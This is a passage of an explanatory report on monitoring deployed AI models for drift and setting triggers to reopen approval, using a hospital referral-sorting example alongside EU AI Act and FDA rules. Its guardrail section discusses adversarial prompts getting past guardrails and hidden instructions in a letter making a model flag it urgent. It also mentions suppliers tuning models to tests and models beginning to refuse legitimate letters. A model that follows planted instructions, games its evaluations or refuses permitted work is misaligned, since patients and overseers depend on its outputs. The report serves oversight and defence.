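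These figures assume that letters are independent, clinicians label them correctly, and the miss rate jumps to 5% when the score is at zero. Wald's approximation also assumes that the score lands exactly on the threshold, but the last miss usually pushes it past. Pepelyshev and Polunchenko (2015), in *Real-time financial surveillance via quickest change-point detection methods*, give formulas that correct for this. With the correction, the 246 letters become about 267, which takes 11 days if every letter is checked and 53 if one in five is, and false alarms occur about once every 16,000 letters.

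A more serious problem is that the hospital doesn't know its baseline exactly. Its test of 600 letters is compatible with a true miss rate of 3%. If that were the rate, a chart with a threshold of 5 would raise an alarm about once every 1,300 letters, even though the model hadn't changed and still met the 4% limit. Testing more letters to set the baseline would reduce this risk.

Some charts also adjust each step for the difficulty of the case. A missed handwritten letter then counts for less than a missed typed one, because the model was already worse at handwriting. Such an adjustment is fair when judging a surgeon who takes on harder patients. But if more doctors start writing by hand, patients face a higher miss rate whatever the reason, and an adjusted chart may not signal the rise. The hospital should use the unadjusted chart to detect the problem and the adjusted one to help find its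 cause.

### Tests that allow constant checking

A CUSUM controls how often false alarms occur, but if it runs long enough it will eventually raise one. Another family of tests limits the chance of *ever* raising a false alarm, however often anyone looks. Timans, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift*, build theirs as a series of bets against the claim that a system's error rate is at most *ε*. An imaginary gambler starts with €1, and after *t* letters has:

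*M<sub>t</sub>* = the product, for *i* from 1 to *t*, of [1 + *λ<sub>i</sub>*(*z<sub>i</sub>* − *ε*)]

Here *z<sub>i</sub>* is 1 if the model misses urgent letter *i* and 0 if it catches it. The gambler must choose the stake *λ<sub>i</sub>* before seeing the result. If the error rate is no higher than *ε*, none of the bets is favourable, and the chance of ever turning €1 into €20 is at most one in 20. The hospital can therefore raise an alarm at €20 with at most a 5% chance of a false alarm. In general, the threshold is €1/*δ*, where *δ* is the highest acceptable chance of a false alarm.

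If the hospital sets *ε* at 2% and the stake at about 1.53, each miss multiplies the money by 2.5 and each catch multiplies it by 0.969. The logarithms of these numbers are exactly the CUSUM's steps, so any given letter counts equally in both methods. But the gambler's money can keep shrinking while the model works well. If the miss rate is 5% from the start, the gambler needs about 184 letters to reach €20. If the miss rate is 2% for the first 1,000 letters and then rises to 5%, the gambler needs another 930, because most of the money is gone by then.

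Smaller stakes during good periods would limit the losses. The hospital could also restart the test every quarter and accept a 5% chance of a false alarm each time. A betting test with varying stakes raised false alarms on only 3% of Li's streams in which nothing had changed.

The hospital could instead set *ε* at 4% and test the acceptance criterion directly. If the true rate were 5%, the test would need almost 2,500 urgent letters on average, even with the best stake. That would take 99 working days with every letter checked. The CUSUM needed only 246 letters, because 5% is much easier to tell apart from 2% than from 4%. A hospital that waited to prove that the model had broken the limit would therefore take about ten times as long to act as one that responded to a change from the baseline.

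### Harm to small groups

Suppose that one urgent letter a day concerns a child. After an update, the model's miss rate for children rises from 2% to 20%, while the rate for adults stays at 2%. The overall rate is then:

0.96 × 2% + 0.04 × 20% = 2.7%

This is well below the 4% limit. Even if every letter were checked, the CUSUM with a threshold of 5 would need more than 2,000 urgent letters on average to raise an alarm. That would take over 80 working days, and in that time the model would miss about 16 urgent letters about children instead of one or two. A separate chart for letters about children, set to detect a rise in the miss rate from 2% to 20%, would need about 17 urgent letters, or 17 working days.

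Li's experiments support using separate charts. A monitor that pooled all topics never detected a mild decline in only one, but separate monitors could. Farran's monitor also took much longer to detect drift when it was local. In the X-ray study, changing the mix of hospital sites changed the average scores by less than 3%, but scores for individual conditions changed more. For this reason, *TRIAGE*, a review of how to evaluate clinical AI, recommends monitoring subgroups.

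Adding more charts increases the chance of a false alarm. Ten independent betting tests, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, have a 40% chance of producing at least one. Baselines for small groups are also uncertain. If 24 of the hospital's 600 test letters concerned children and the model missed none of them, the upper bound on the miss rate for children would still be about 12%, so the hospital couldn't be sure that the rate was 2% even at the time of the test.

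The hospital would do better to pick a few groups in advance, based on who could be badly hurt, and check a larger share of the letters about them. If 4% of all letters are about children, reading every one of those would take about 40 minutes a day.

### Repeating fixed prompts

Fixed test prompts avoid the noise from a changing mix of letters, but the hospital has to run each one many times because the model's answers vary. Suppose the model used to label one urgent letter correctly 88% of the time and now does so only 70% of the time. With 30 runs before the change and 30 after, *z* would typically be about 1.7, barely over the 5% line. If 20 letters showed the same fall, the combined *z* would be more than 7.

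Repeated runs don't measure how the system handles letters outside the test set, so the hospital should usually pay for more letters before more repeats. *RADE* recommends testing each update on a new set of cases as well as the fixed one.

Monitoring also needs to count failed runs. *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* excluded refusals and technical errors when measuring the normal variation of two models. That may suit a study of wording, but if the hospital's model starts refusing letters about child abuse, monitoring that excludes refusals would miss the drift.

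Researchers who make many comparisons need very strict thresholds. In their log-probability study, Chauvin and colleagues compared each day's 24 hourly results with the previous day's, and reported a change only when the difference was at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average. Testing at the 5% level could have raised tens of thousands of false alarms. But comparing adjacent days can miss gradual drift, because the reference drifts too, so the hospital should compare new answers with those it saved at approval.

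Even a supplier can struggle to tell a real decline from noise. In March and April 2026, Anthropic made three changes to Claude Code that reduced its quality. It lowered the default amount of reasoning, introduced a fault that kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning, and told the model to write shorter answers. According to *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, Anthropic at first found users' complaints hard to distinguish from normal variation in feedback, and its internal tests did not reproduce the problems. It had tested the instruction to write shorter answers for weeks without seeing a decline, but one test in a broader set later showed a 3% drop.

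Detecting a small drop in performance requires many test tasks. If a model's success rate falls from 80% to 77%, the developer needs about 2,300 independent tasks for each version to have an 80% chance of detecting the fall with a test at the 5% significance level.

### When an AI grader supplies the labels

A second language model can act as a grader, reading letters and deciding which are urgent. It can read all 500 every day, but it will make mistakes of its own. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, correct for them with a small number of human labels. In its simplest form, their estimate is:

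miss rate = grader's figure for unchecked letters + (human figure − grader's figure) for checked letters

Suppose the grader estimates a miss rate of 4% on the unchecked letters and 3% on the checked ones, while clinicians find a rate of 5% on the checked ones. The corrected estimate is then 4% + (5% − 3%), or 6%. As long as people check a random sample, the correction works on average even if the grader is poor, though a better grader makes the estimate less noisy. The method then applies a test that remains valid however often anyone looks at the results.

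Zhang and colleagues tried this method on a small question-answering model, with one human label for every 15 unlabelled answers. They made the questions harder from step 200, and the model's average error passed the permitted level at step 280. The method raised an alarm at about step 500, a modest improvement on step 530 for human labels alone.

Both methods monitored the average error since the start, so late changes take longer to show. If the hospital's model ran for a year at 2% and then jumped to 5%, the average would take another 125 working days to pass 3%, even with perfect labels. A hospital using either method should restart the average regularly.

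A grader can also change. If a supplier's update makes it stricter, the hospital's model may appear to get worse, while a more lenient grader can hide a real decline. Li's solution is to keep a fixed set of items with human labels and have the current grader rescore them at regular intervals. Changes in the hospital's model or its letters can't affect those items, so if the gap between the grader's scores and the human labels changes, the grader has changed.

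Li tried this with 200 fixed items, inserting one after every five ordinary items. When Gemini 3.5 Flash replaced Gemini 3.1 Pro as the grader, scores became slightly more lenient. The test detected this in all 60 runs on chatbot answers and 50 of 60 on summaries, typically after about 500 ordinary items. With 50 fixed items, inserted a quarter as often, it detected the change in four of 60 runs on each. When Li made the grader artificially harsher, the smaller set revealed the change so slowly that, in 48 of 60 runs on chatbot answers, the test wrongly attributed it to the product.

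The average gap doesn't reveal every kind of change. Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, had old and new versions of three open models score the same research proposals. The new Qwen and Mistral models were both more lenient on average, but the new Mistral gave 93% of the proposals the same score, even though its written comments still differed between proposals. Shifting Qwen's scores by a constant could largely correct their average, but nothing could recover the distinctions that Mistral's scores no longer made.

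Zhang and Yang propose auditing about 200 gradings before switching to a new version. They found that the new Gemma model looked clearly stricter on specially constructed test proposals but much less so on ordinary ones. Fixed items should therefore resemble the grader's daily work.

Fixed items cannot reveal when an unchanged grader agrees with people less often because users, policies or cases have changed. *PromptOps* (2026) calls this "judge drift". For example, a grader not updated for the new referral guideline would still score the old letters correctly.

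Only fresh human labels can expose this. *The Lifecycle of LLM-as-a-Judge for Large-Scale Recommendation Explanations* (2026) describes a company that has people label about 300 new items a week, with extra items from the newer parts of its catalogue. The company compares both the grader and each rater with the majority opinion, so that it doesn't expect the grader to agree with the majority more closely than people do.

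A random sample of 300 letters would take the hospital ten hours to read and include only about 15 urgent ones. The hospital could learn more in the same time by oversampling letters that its model didn't flag but the grader called urgent, and giving them less weight when it calculated the miss rate. It would still need to read some letters that both models called routine, because both may miss the same kinds of urgent letter.

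## Which events should reopen the decision?

A monitoring alarm is often a slow way to learn that an approval no longer holds. If the hospital's clinicians check one letter in five, a rise in the miss rate from 2% to 5% takes about 49 working days to set off the alarm, and the model misses about 37 extra urgent letters in that time. The hospital may know the cause much sooner, because the supplier has announced a new version or a clinic has begun using the flags for something else. An approval therefore needs several kinds of trigger:

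| Trigger | Example at the hospital | Strength | Blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|
| A change to the system | The supplier announces a new version | The hospital can test before the change reaches patients | Silent updates, and changes outside the system |
| A monitoring alarm | Misses push the chart over its threshold | It can catch a rise in errors from any cause | It is slow and can overlook harm to small groups |
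| An incident or near miss | A patient whose letter the model missed collapses while waiting | It gives direct evidence of how harm happens | Staff may not connect the harm with the AI |
| A new use or user group | Receptionists quote the flags to callers | It can catch problems that no error rate reveals | Staff may not think of the use as new |
| New knowledge about the old tests | Clinicians find that they mislabelled 30 test letters | It applies even if nothing else has changed | Somebody has to look at the old tests again |
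| A new law or threat | Researchers show how to hide instructions in a letter | It brings in knowledge from outside | Somebody has to follow the news and see that it matters |
| A fixed review date | The approval runs out after six months | It works even if nobody has noticed anything | It ignores what happens between reviews |

The first trigger misses a silent update, but the alarm may detect the update's effects. An incident can reopen the decision only if someone reports it as an AI problem. This was difficult at the VA because its safety-reporting system had no category for AI. A flawed test can affect the most hospitals, because every hospital that relied on it may have to reopen its decision.

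### When the supplier changes something

Abraham and Bucknall want suppliers to follow three triggers, in place of phrases such as "material change" that leave room for argument:

| Trigger | What sets it off | What the supplier must do |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | A large shift in benchmark scores, a significant change in what the model refuses, or a new dangerous ability | Evaluate the model again in full |
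| Drift | Answers to a large fixed set of prompts move past a threshold | Update the documentation |
| Component | A change to instructions, filters, document retrieval, routing, tools, reasoning budget or the software that splits text into tokens | Disclose the change in a log within a fixed time |

Abraham and Bucknall do not specify the thresholds. The component trigger would probably help customers most, because it applies even if nobody has measured a change in behaviour. It would cover many of the changes that suppliers now make without notice.

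The supplier's response may still be too mild for a particular customer. This scheme would probably have treated GPT-4's switch from "[yes]" to "[Yes]" as drift and required only new documentation, although it could have stopped the hospital's software from recognising any urgent letter. The hospital should therefore reopen its decision whenever it receives notice of any of these changes, and decide for itself how much to test.

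### When the system gets a new job

Some changes need a review even if they make the system more accurate. Biranchi Poudyal's *University AI updates need renewed academic approval* (Internet Policy Review, 2026) describes an imaginary university that approves a tool to help lecturers write feedback. An update then lets the tool propose grades and upload them, and the lecturer only has to click "Confirm". The grades may be accurate, but the university never decided that software could propose them.

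Feedback helps students learn, while grades often decide whether they can continue. For Poudyal, the question is whether the university can still justify the grade as a valid judgement of the student's learning. A better accuracy score from the supplier doesn't answer that. Monitoring is also unlikely to prompt anyone to ask it, because if lecturers confirm nearly every grade, the records look the same whether they agree with the tool or have stopped reading the essays.

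Poudyal would review a tool's approval when the tool moves from feedback to grading, when its role in misconduct cases changes, or when human intervention is postponed until after the first results. Officials with authority over assessment would decide. Technical and purchasing staff would supply most of the evidence about what had changed, and students could help identify possible harms.

Errors matter, especially in misconduct cases. Poudyal cites an older study in which seven detectors of AI-written text wrongly flagged an average of 61.3% of English-test essays by non-native speakers. Current products may do better, but a supplier that changes a detector's threshold could still expose some students to more investigations.

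Someone still has to decide whether to approve the update and answer for that decision. More accurate grades may be a good reason to approve it, since they could benefit students whoever proposes them. Universities already disagree about using AI in grading. The University of Melbourne lets staff use AI to help evaluate students' work, provided that they review its output and remain responsible. The University of Sydney bans AI-generated marks in assessments that count towards a final result. The two could reasonably respond differently to the same update.

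### From a note on file to suspension

If every trigger led to a full re-evaluation, staff would soon have a reason to stop reporting small changes. Srivastava proposes a graded response. For each piece of evidence, the organisation lists the parts of the system on which it depends and rates each part as critical, relevant or peripheral. The response then depends on the rating and the size of the change:

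| Size of the change | If the part is critical | If it is relevant | If it is peripheral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | Review the evidence | Note on file | Note on file |
| Minor change | Repeat the test | Review the evidence | Note on file |
| Major change | Treat the evidence as invalid | Repeat the test | Review the evidence |

In a review, a person confirms that the evidence still holds. Evidence that needs a retest can support the existing authorisation until a stated deadline, but not an extension to new work. If essential evidence becomes invalid or needs a retest, the person who granted the authorisation must reconsider it.

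At the hospital, the 600-letter test depends critically on the model, so a major new version invalidates it. A drill of how quickly staff can switch the model off may depend on the model only peripherally, in which case someone only needs to confirm that it still applies. Evidence with no list of dependencies needs a retest after any change larger than a patch, which gives staff a good reason to write the list.

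This scheme's weakness is that a small edit can have a large effect, as when the clerk in the earlier example left one urgent condition out of the draft referral criteria. Where possible, the hospital should judge a change by how many results it alters on the hospital's own letters, rather than by the supplier's label.

Srivastava suggests separate responses for things that go wrong. Serious harm would stop the system until someone had reviewed it, and repeated near misses would lead to a repair and an independent retest. If a safeguard failed its retest, the decision would go to a higher authority, or the system would stop if that safeguard was the only barrier. The hospital might combine these ideas as follows:

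| Event | First response | Who may order it |
|---|---|---|
| The supplier corrects a spelling mistake in a menu | Note on file | System owner |
| The supplier announces a new version | Test it before switching | System owner |
| The monitoring chart reaches 3 | Clinicians read every letter while the owner looks for a cause | Anyone who runs the chart |
| Receptionists quote the flags to callers | Stop that use, but keep sorting letters | Any manager |
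| The chart reaches 5, or a missed letter leads to serious harm | Suspend the model | Any senior clinician on duty |

With two chart thresholds, a weak signal can prompt a limited response. A threshold of 3 gives about one false alarm a year, which is too many if each alarm means switching the model off but tolerable if it only means extra reading. If clinicians start to read every letter when the chart reaches 3, the chart reaches 5 about 30 working days after the rise instead of 49, and the extra misses fall from 37 to about 22.

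More people should be able to suspend the model than to restart it, because a mistaken restart can leave urgent patients waiting without anyone knowing. If someone suspends the model by mistake, staff must sort 500 letters a day by hand, which is about 17 hours of work at two minutes each. For systems that could do serious harm, Srivastava also wants the person who authorises use to be neither the system's business owner nor the person in charge of evaluating it.

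### How long an approval should last

If an authorisation has an expiry date, the system has to stop unless someone renews it. Srivastava says an authorisation should not outlast the evidence it depends on, and suggests a maximum of 90, 180 or 365 days, depending on the possible harm and how well the organisation can detect and prevent it. The hospital would probably get 90 days, because a patient could get much worse during the 49 days its alarm takes to go off. In 90 days, clinicians who check one letter in five would see about 320 urgent letters, roughly half as many as in the original test.

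Saparning (2026), in *AI Deployment Authorisation*, goes further and proposes a digital certificate that works as a licence to operate. It would cover one system, one purpose and one legal jurisdiction. The system would get scores from 0 to 100 for risk, alignment with human goals and rules, effects on third parties, human control, and the quality of its records. In high-risk uses, every score would have to reach its threshold, so high accuracy couldn't make up for a missing off switch. (A high score for risk presumably means low risk.)

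The certificate would expire on a fixed date. It could also become invalid after a serious incident, the discovery of faulty evidence, a change beyond the approved scope, or a change in the regulator's thresholds. Saparning would let regulators, insurers and infrastructure operators each end an authorisation, and would suspend it automatically if a score fell too low.

An outside body has less reason than the hospital's managers to keep a failing system. But automatic suspension needs a reliable alarm. Suspending the system whenever the hospital's chart reached 3 would shut down a sound model about once a year. Saparning's scheme is only a proposal and provides no evidence that the five scores could predict harm.

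### Policies that require monitoring but lack a trigger

In *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?*, Lugo and Davis (2026) examined the policies US defence programmes follow when they buy software. They imagined a system that recommends targets to a human operator and worked through the plans its programme office would have to write. They did the same for conventional flight-planning software, to separate problems specific to AI from general weaknesses in the policies. Then they judged whether the guidance on five subjects was explicit, partial or absent.

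Guidance on testing the targeting system was explicit, although much of the detail was in supplementary documents that a programme office might overlook. Guidance on managing the system after purchase was partial, because it supported monitoring and control of updates but did not fully specify how to detect drift, what performance was too low, or when to retrain the model. Lugo and Davis classed this as a missing decision gate or trigger, and found the same kind of gap in the guidance on human oversight. An office could therefore follow the guidance, see the model's performance fall, and still have no clear rule for when to authorise it again.

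The study is limited because one analyst assigned all the ratings, the targeting system was imaginary, and the analysis covered only the planning phase. Real programmes may have filled the gap with local rules, though these would probably differ between offices.

### Does NIST's proof show that guardrails need constant updating?

In June 2026, NIST announced a mathematical proof that no finite set of guardrails can withstand every adversarial prompt. Guardrails are the rules and filters meant to stop a model from helping with forbidden requests, and an adversarial prompt is one written to get past them. NIST concluded that organisations should keep searching for new attacks, keep updating their guardrails, and prepare to limit the damage when an attack succeeds.

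The proof appears in a paper by a NIST scientist, Vassilev (2025), in *Robust AI Security and Alignment*. The journal *IEEE Security & Privacy* published Vassilev's article in May 2026. It builds on Kurt Gödel's 1931 theorem that no consistent, finite set of rules can prove every truth of arithmetic, in a later form by Gregory Chaitin that uses the lengths of computer programs. The argument goes like this:

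1. Take a policy that forbids infinitely many prompts. This is easy to arrange, because anyone can lengthen a forbidden prompt by adding harmless text.
2. Choose a number *n*. For a forbidden prompt *x*, consider the statement "every program that outputs *x* is longer than *n* bits".
3. Only finitely many programs have *n* bits or fewer, and each outputs at most one prompt. The statement is therefore true for infinitely many forbidden prompts.
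4. Suppose a checker could verify a proof of the statement for some prompt. A program could then search through all forbidden prompts and all possible proofs, and output the first prompt for which the checker accepts a proof.
5. Apart from some fixed code, this program needs only the number *n*, which takes about log<sub>2</sub> *n* bits to write. If *n* is a million and the fixed code takes 10,000 bits, the program has about 10,020 bits.
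6. This short program outputs a prompt that supposedly only programs longer than a million bits can output. That is a contradiction, so the checker can't verify the statement for any prompt once *n* is large enough.

Vassilev's argument assumes unlimited prompts and computing power, and a checker that never accepts a false proof. It shows that the checker cannot verify some truths about the length of the programs that can output a forbidden prompt. But a guardrail can block a prompt without this information. Vassilev also defines forbidden prompts as those that the policy "deems unacceptable and blocks", so the policy blocks the prompts in the proof.

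The theorem alone doesn't justify NIST's reading that attackers can always get through. It applies even to a guardrail that refuses every prompt. Such a guardrail would be useless, but no adversarial prompt could get past it.

Vassilev also offers a version for real models, which have a maximum prompt length. In one of the two cases in that proof, the statement about program length is false. A checker should not verify false statements, so its failure to verify this one does not show a limitation.

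*No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (Amer, Kinczel and Long, 2026) considers a model that could produce any text, and a guard that must block every forbidden output and pass every permitted one. It proves that such a guard exists exactly when an algorithm can decide, for every possible output, whether the policy forbids it. A list of banned phrases meets this condition, but a ban on programs that would delete files when run does not, because no algorithm can work out in every case what a program will do.

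For a policy like the ban on file-deleting programs, every guard makes infinitely many mistakes. But Amer and colleagues point out that this sets no minimum for the average error rate, because the mistakes could all involve texts that nobody ever writes. They recommend stating such a policy as a tolerated error rate for a specific use and kind of attacker. They also note that a monitor can sometimes enforce a rule exactly by watching a program's actions and stopping any forbidden action, even one that nobody could have predicted from the text.

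NIST's policy conclusion doesn't follow from either theorem. If every finite set of guardrails were vulnerable to some attack, an updated set would be too, so the theorem would give no reason to think that updating helps. NIST also makes a better argument, which is economic. If defenders keep blocking the attacks they know about, finding a new one may eventually cost more than attackers can afford. Vassilev also cites a public competition that provides good evidence that guardrails need work, since repeated attempts broke nearly every AI agent even though only about 3% of individual prompt attacks succeeded.

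This argument supports treating a newly published attack as a reason to reopen the decision. If researchers show that hidden text in a referral letter can make a model flag the letter as urgent, the hospital should test its own model for the same weakness. But the argument is about attackers, so it doesn't show how often the hospital should check for ordinary drift.

### When is a review worth its cost?

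In general, a review is worth doing when:

*p* × *L* > *C*

Here *p* is the probability that a change is harmful, *L* is the loss that a review would prevent if the change is harmful, and *C* is the cost of the review. The hospital has to express *L* and *C* in the same unit, such as hours of staff time.

The avoidable loss is usually smaller than the total loss. Srivastava calculates it by multiplying the total by the probabilities that someone detects the problem, that they then act in time, and that their action contains the harm. At a 5% miss rate, the hospital's model misses 0.75 more urgent letters a day than at 2%. If a test reveals the higher rate but only a committee that meets in six weeks can stop the model, the model will miss about 22 more urgent letters in the meantime than it would have at 2%.

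Suppose the supplier announces a new version and the hospital has pinned the old one, so it can test before switching. It could run its 600 old letters through the new version and spend four hours reading those whose results changed. Or it could do that and also have clinicians read every new letter for a week. They already read 100 of the 500 letters each day, so reading the other 400 for five days would take another 67 hours.

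| Response to an announced update | Extra staff time | Extra letters missed after a rise to 5% |
|---|---|---|
| Switch and wait for the alarm | None | 37 |
| Test on the old letters first | 4 hours | Almost none, if the old letters reveal the fault |
| Test for a week on old and new letters first | About 70 hours | Almost none, if either set reveals the fault |

With the pass mark of 15 misses in 600, a version that misses 5% of urgent letters would fail the old test more than 99% of the time. A version that still misses 2% would fail about 15% of the time and need further testing. The week of new letters is a weaker test because it includes only about 125 urgent ones. If the hospital treated six or more misses among them as a warning, it would detect a rise to 5% only about 60% of the time.

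To weigh testing time against missed letters, the hospital must decide how much staff time it would spend to prevent one miss. The more sensitive setting considered earlier took four hours of reading for each miss prevented. At that rate, preventing 37 misses justifies 148 hours, so the old-letter test is worthwhile if at least 3% of updates are harmful, and the full week only if about half are. At 20 hours per missed letter, the full week is worthwhile if about one update in ten is harmful.

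The hospital should therefore test every announced update on the old letters. It should add the week of new letters if that test finds worrying changes, or if the update affects something the old letters can't test. If the hospital uses an alias and can't test before the switch, a harmful update would cause about four extra misses during a week of testing on the live system, still far fewer than 37.

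The calculation depends on a guess about *p*. The studies of version changes don't provide an estimate, because they mostly measured whether behaviour changed and not whether customers were worse off. With perhaps six updates a year, one hospital would take years to estimate *p*, so hospitals that use the same model have good reason to share results. Faster monitoring reduces the value of a review. With an alarm threshold of 3, waiting would lead to about 19 extra misses instead of 37, and the share of harmful updates needed to justify either test would double.

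### Gamed thresholds and routine approvals

Any published threshold gives people a reason to stay just below it. Abraham and Bucknall acknowledge that suppliers may tune their models to the tests while behaviour drifts in areas the tests don't cover. They suggest changing the tests regularly or letting qualified outsiders run secret ones, though they don't expect this to eliminate the problem. Saparning would require documents to support every score and use digital signatures to reveal tampering. That would make forgery harder, but a signature can't show that the test was good.

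A supplier could also split a large change into small ones. Ten patches that each raise the miss rate by 0.3 percentage points would take it from 2% to 5%, although none would look important alone. Srivastava acknowledges that the graded scheme doesn't handle this and recommends a limit on accumulated changes. The hospital should also compare each new version with the one it approved, not just the previous one.

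The hospital's own managers could delay an alarm by having clinicians check fewer letters. If clinicians checked one letter in 20, the chart would take about 197 working days to detect the rise to 5%, and the model would miss about 148 extra urgent letters in that time. A fall in the checking rate should therefore be enough to reopen the decision. Srivastava would also set aside some of the monitoring budget for random audits, and would never treat a lack of alarms from an unmonitored part of the system as evidence of safety.

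Frequent reviews can also make a careless panel look reliable. Suppose the hospital holds 40 reviews a year and only two involve a real fault. A panel that approved everything without reading it would be right 38 times. Amer and colleagues warn that a human approval step alone isn't responsible oversight, and that reviewers need the information, time and authority to challenge results or suspend use.

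Graded responses help by keeping trivial changes away from the panel. The hospital could also test the panel as it tests the nurse, by occasionally submitting a file with a known fault. If the panel approves that file, the hospital has good reason to recheck the panel's other recent approvals.

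## Which changes need a new approval by law?

The hospital chooses its own triggers for reopening the decision, but the law adds one for some products. A supplier that changes a high-risk AI system in the European Union, or an AI medical device in the United States, may need a new approval before customers can use the new version. Legislators in both places let suppliers get planned changes approved in advance. The law in both places covers only changes that somebody makes to the product, so it leaves out much of the drift that worries a hospital.

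### Substantial modification in the EU

The EU AI Act requires a provider to complete a conformity assessment before selling a high-risk system. The provider or an outside body checks that the system meets the Act's requirements, such as those on accuracy, data quality and human oversight. Article 43(4) requires a new assessment after any "substantial modification". Under Article 3(23), a change is substantial if the provider did not plan it in the first assessment and it either affects compliance with those requirements or alters the system's intended purpose.

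Suppose the hospital's letter-sorting model counts as a medical device that needs outside certification, which would make it high-risk. If the supplier swaps in a new model that misses 6% of urgent letters instead of 2%, the change is probably substantial, because accuracy is one of the requirements. If the supplier starts selling the tool for suggesting diagnoses, the change is substantial however good the suggestions are. An update that raises the miss rate from 2% to 2.5% is harder to classify, because the Act doesn't state how much accuracy must change before the change "affects" compliance.

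A provider can avoid a new assessment by describing future changes in advance. When a system keeps learning after the sale, a change is not substantial if the provider specified it at the first assessment and included it in the technical documentation. *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* points out that the Act doesn't say how detailed the description must be. "Retrain on new letters to improve accuracy" could cover almost any update, while a description that gives the data, the test and the pass mark would cover very few. European medical-device law has no direct equivalent of "substantial modification", so a manufacturer may have to judge the same update by two different sets of criteria.

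### When the customer becomes the provider

Most of the Act's duties fall on the provider, but under Article 25 a customer becomes the provider if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, makes a substantial modification to one, or changes the purpose of an ordinary system so that it becomes high-risk. The original provider then no longer counts as the provider of that system, though it must usually still supply information and technical access.

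The hospital could take on new legal duties without realising it by changing a system's purpose. If it bought a general-purpose chatbot and wrote its own instructions for sorting referrals, it may have given the chatbot a high-risk purpose that the developer never intended. The hospital would then need the conformity assessment, the documentation and the monitoring system. A developer that has clearly ruled out high-risk uses doesn't have to hand over its documentation, so the hospital might have to show that a model it can't inspect is accurate and robust.

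### Duties after the sale, and when they start

Article 72 requires the provider of a high-risk system to collect and analyse data on its performance while it is in use, and to check that it still complies. If the system doesn't comply, the provider must correct, disable, withdraw or recall it. Customers must monitor the system as the instructions describe. If they have reason to think even correct use may be dangerous, they must tell the provider and the authorities and suspend use.

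Providers must also report serious incidents to national authorities under Article 73. They generally have 15 days after learning of an incident, but only 10 if someone has died and 2 if critical infrastructure has been seriously disrupted. For AI medical devices, this duty covers only breaches of laws protecting fundamental rights, because device law has its own procedure for reporting injuries.

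Providers of high-risk systems do not have to meet these obligations yet. The original date was 2 August 2026. As White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* explains, EU legislators fast-tracked an amendment to postpone it. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines introduces new rules* records that the amendment, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, took effect on 27 July, six days before the deadline. The new dates are:

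| Kind of high-risk system | Examples | Rules apply from |
|---|---|---|
| Stand-alone | Recruitment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement | 2 December 2027 |
| Part of a product that EU safety law already covers | Medical devices | 2 August 2028 |

The examples come from the National Law Review, and Leaseurope's *New application dates high risk AI system rules* gives both dates. Even after those dates, the high-risk rules will generally apply to a system already on the market only if its design changes significantly, though systems meant for public authorities have a separate deadline. A supplier could therefore have a reason to leave an old system unchanged even when an update would help patients.

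### Software changes to American medical devices

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) already requires a new submission before a manufacturer makes a major change to a medical device's intended use, or any change that could significantly affect its safety or effectiveness. For the highest-risk devices, almost any change that affects safety or effectiveness requires a submission. Manufacturers can make smaller changes without a submission, but they must document them and, for the highest-risk devices, also list them in periodic reports.

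The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026) explains that the FDA evaluates a device at one point in time and expects it to stay largely the same. This worked well enough for hardware, but a manufacturer that wanted to retrain an AI model every few months could need a new submission each time. In 2022 Congress therefore gave the FDA explicit power to approve a "predetermined change control plan" along with the device. Later changes that follow the plan don't need a new submission.

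These rules have rarely applied to language models so far. According to *Growth, Specialty Distribution, and Regulatory Pathways of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices*, the FDA had listed 1,614 authorisations of AI devices by June 2026, about three quarters of them in radiology. The Congressional Research Service found no sign that any of the authorised devices used generative AI. US law also excludes software for administrative support and some software that advises clinicians, so the rules might not cover a tool like the hospital's.

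### The three parts of a plan

The FDA issued its final guidance on change control plans for AI devices in December 2024. The current version is *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (August 2025). Both versions recommend the same three parts for a plan, and the 2024 text illustrates them with invented devices. One is intensive care software that sounds an alarm when a patient becomes unstable. Its manufacturer wants to retrain the model to reduce false alarms.

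In the description of modifications, the manufacturer lists each planned change and the performance it should achieve. In the FDA's example, the monitor must give significantly fewer false alarms, while its sensitivity, the share of unstable patients it detects, stays within a set margin of the original device's. The FDA leaves the figures blank. If the original sensitivity were 95% and the margin two points, the manufacturer would have to show that each retrained version detects at least 93% of unstable patients. The description should also cover how often updates will happen, whether they will install automatically, and whether every hospital will get the same version.

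The **modification protocol** sets out how the manufacturer will collect data, retrain the model, test it and release it. Developers must not see the test data during training. The manufacturer should compare each new version with both the original device and the last modified version. If a new version fails for reasons the manufacturer can't resolve, the manufacturer records the failure and doesn't release that version.

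In the **impact assessment**, the manufacturer weighs the benefits and risks of each change, how the changes affect one another, and their cumulative effect. If the monitor gives fewer false alarms, staff may respond faster to real ones. But the retrained model might also fail to sound an alarm for a kind of patient who was rare in the new data.

In the FDA's example, the retrained monitor passes, so the manufacturer updates the label, tells users and files the results without a new submission. The FDA then supposes that a retrained model has the same sensitivity and false alarm rate but can also predict instability before it starts. To advertise this, the manufacturer needs a new submission, because the plan covered detection and had no test for prediction. Poudyal reasons similarly about the university feedback tool that starts proposing grades.

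The plan also doesn't cover a planned change if the manufacturer doesn't follow the protocol. In another example, a company retrains software that recommends ventilator settings for a particular group of patients. The plan allows this, but the company has to judge the results against a different reference standard from the one in its protocol. It therefore needs a new submission, even if the new model is better. Selling a device after departing from its plan would generally break the law, and the FDA could seize the product or go to court. Changing the plan itself usually requires a new submission too.

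The FDA's *Final Guidance* (2025), a webinar for manufacturers, stressed that plans are optional. A company can still make a submission for each significant change, which may be simpler if it updates its product only every few years.

### How many devices have a plan?

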